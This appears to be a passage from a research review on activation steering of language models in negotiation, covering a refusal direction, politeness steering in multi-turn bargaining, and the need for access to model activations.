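A vector for refusal might be a better starting point than one for sycophancy. A 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, cited in the same work, found that a single direction controls refusal of harmful requests in 13 models. No one appears to have tested whether the same direction also affects a model's readiness to turn down a low price, which would suggest a link between harmlessness training and tough bargaining.

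### Steering in a negotiation

No published study appears to have steered both risk attitude and accommodation in a full negotiation. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports steering the agents' manner, but not their attitude to risk, in negotiations with several turns. Steering both agents had a medium-sized effect on how often buyers expressed gratitude, apologised and made indirect requests. Each agent's language depended on its own steering and hardly at all on whether its counterpart was steered.

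The agreement rate and the improvement in price did not change significantly. This suggests that the features behind an accommodating manner are at least partly separate from whatever determines the price. The friendly but demanding agents in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the same. However, both sides were steered, so the effects on price could have cancelled out, as in self-play. Steering only the buyer, against a seller with a fixed script, would avoid this.

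All of these experiments used models that anyone can download, most with fewer than ten billion parameters. Much of the evidence on early concession comes from Claude, GPT and Gemini. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the developers of those three models could try it on them.
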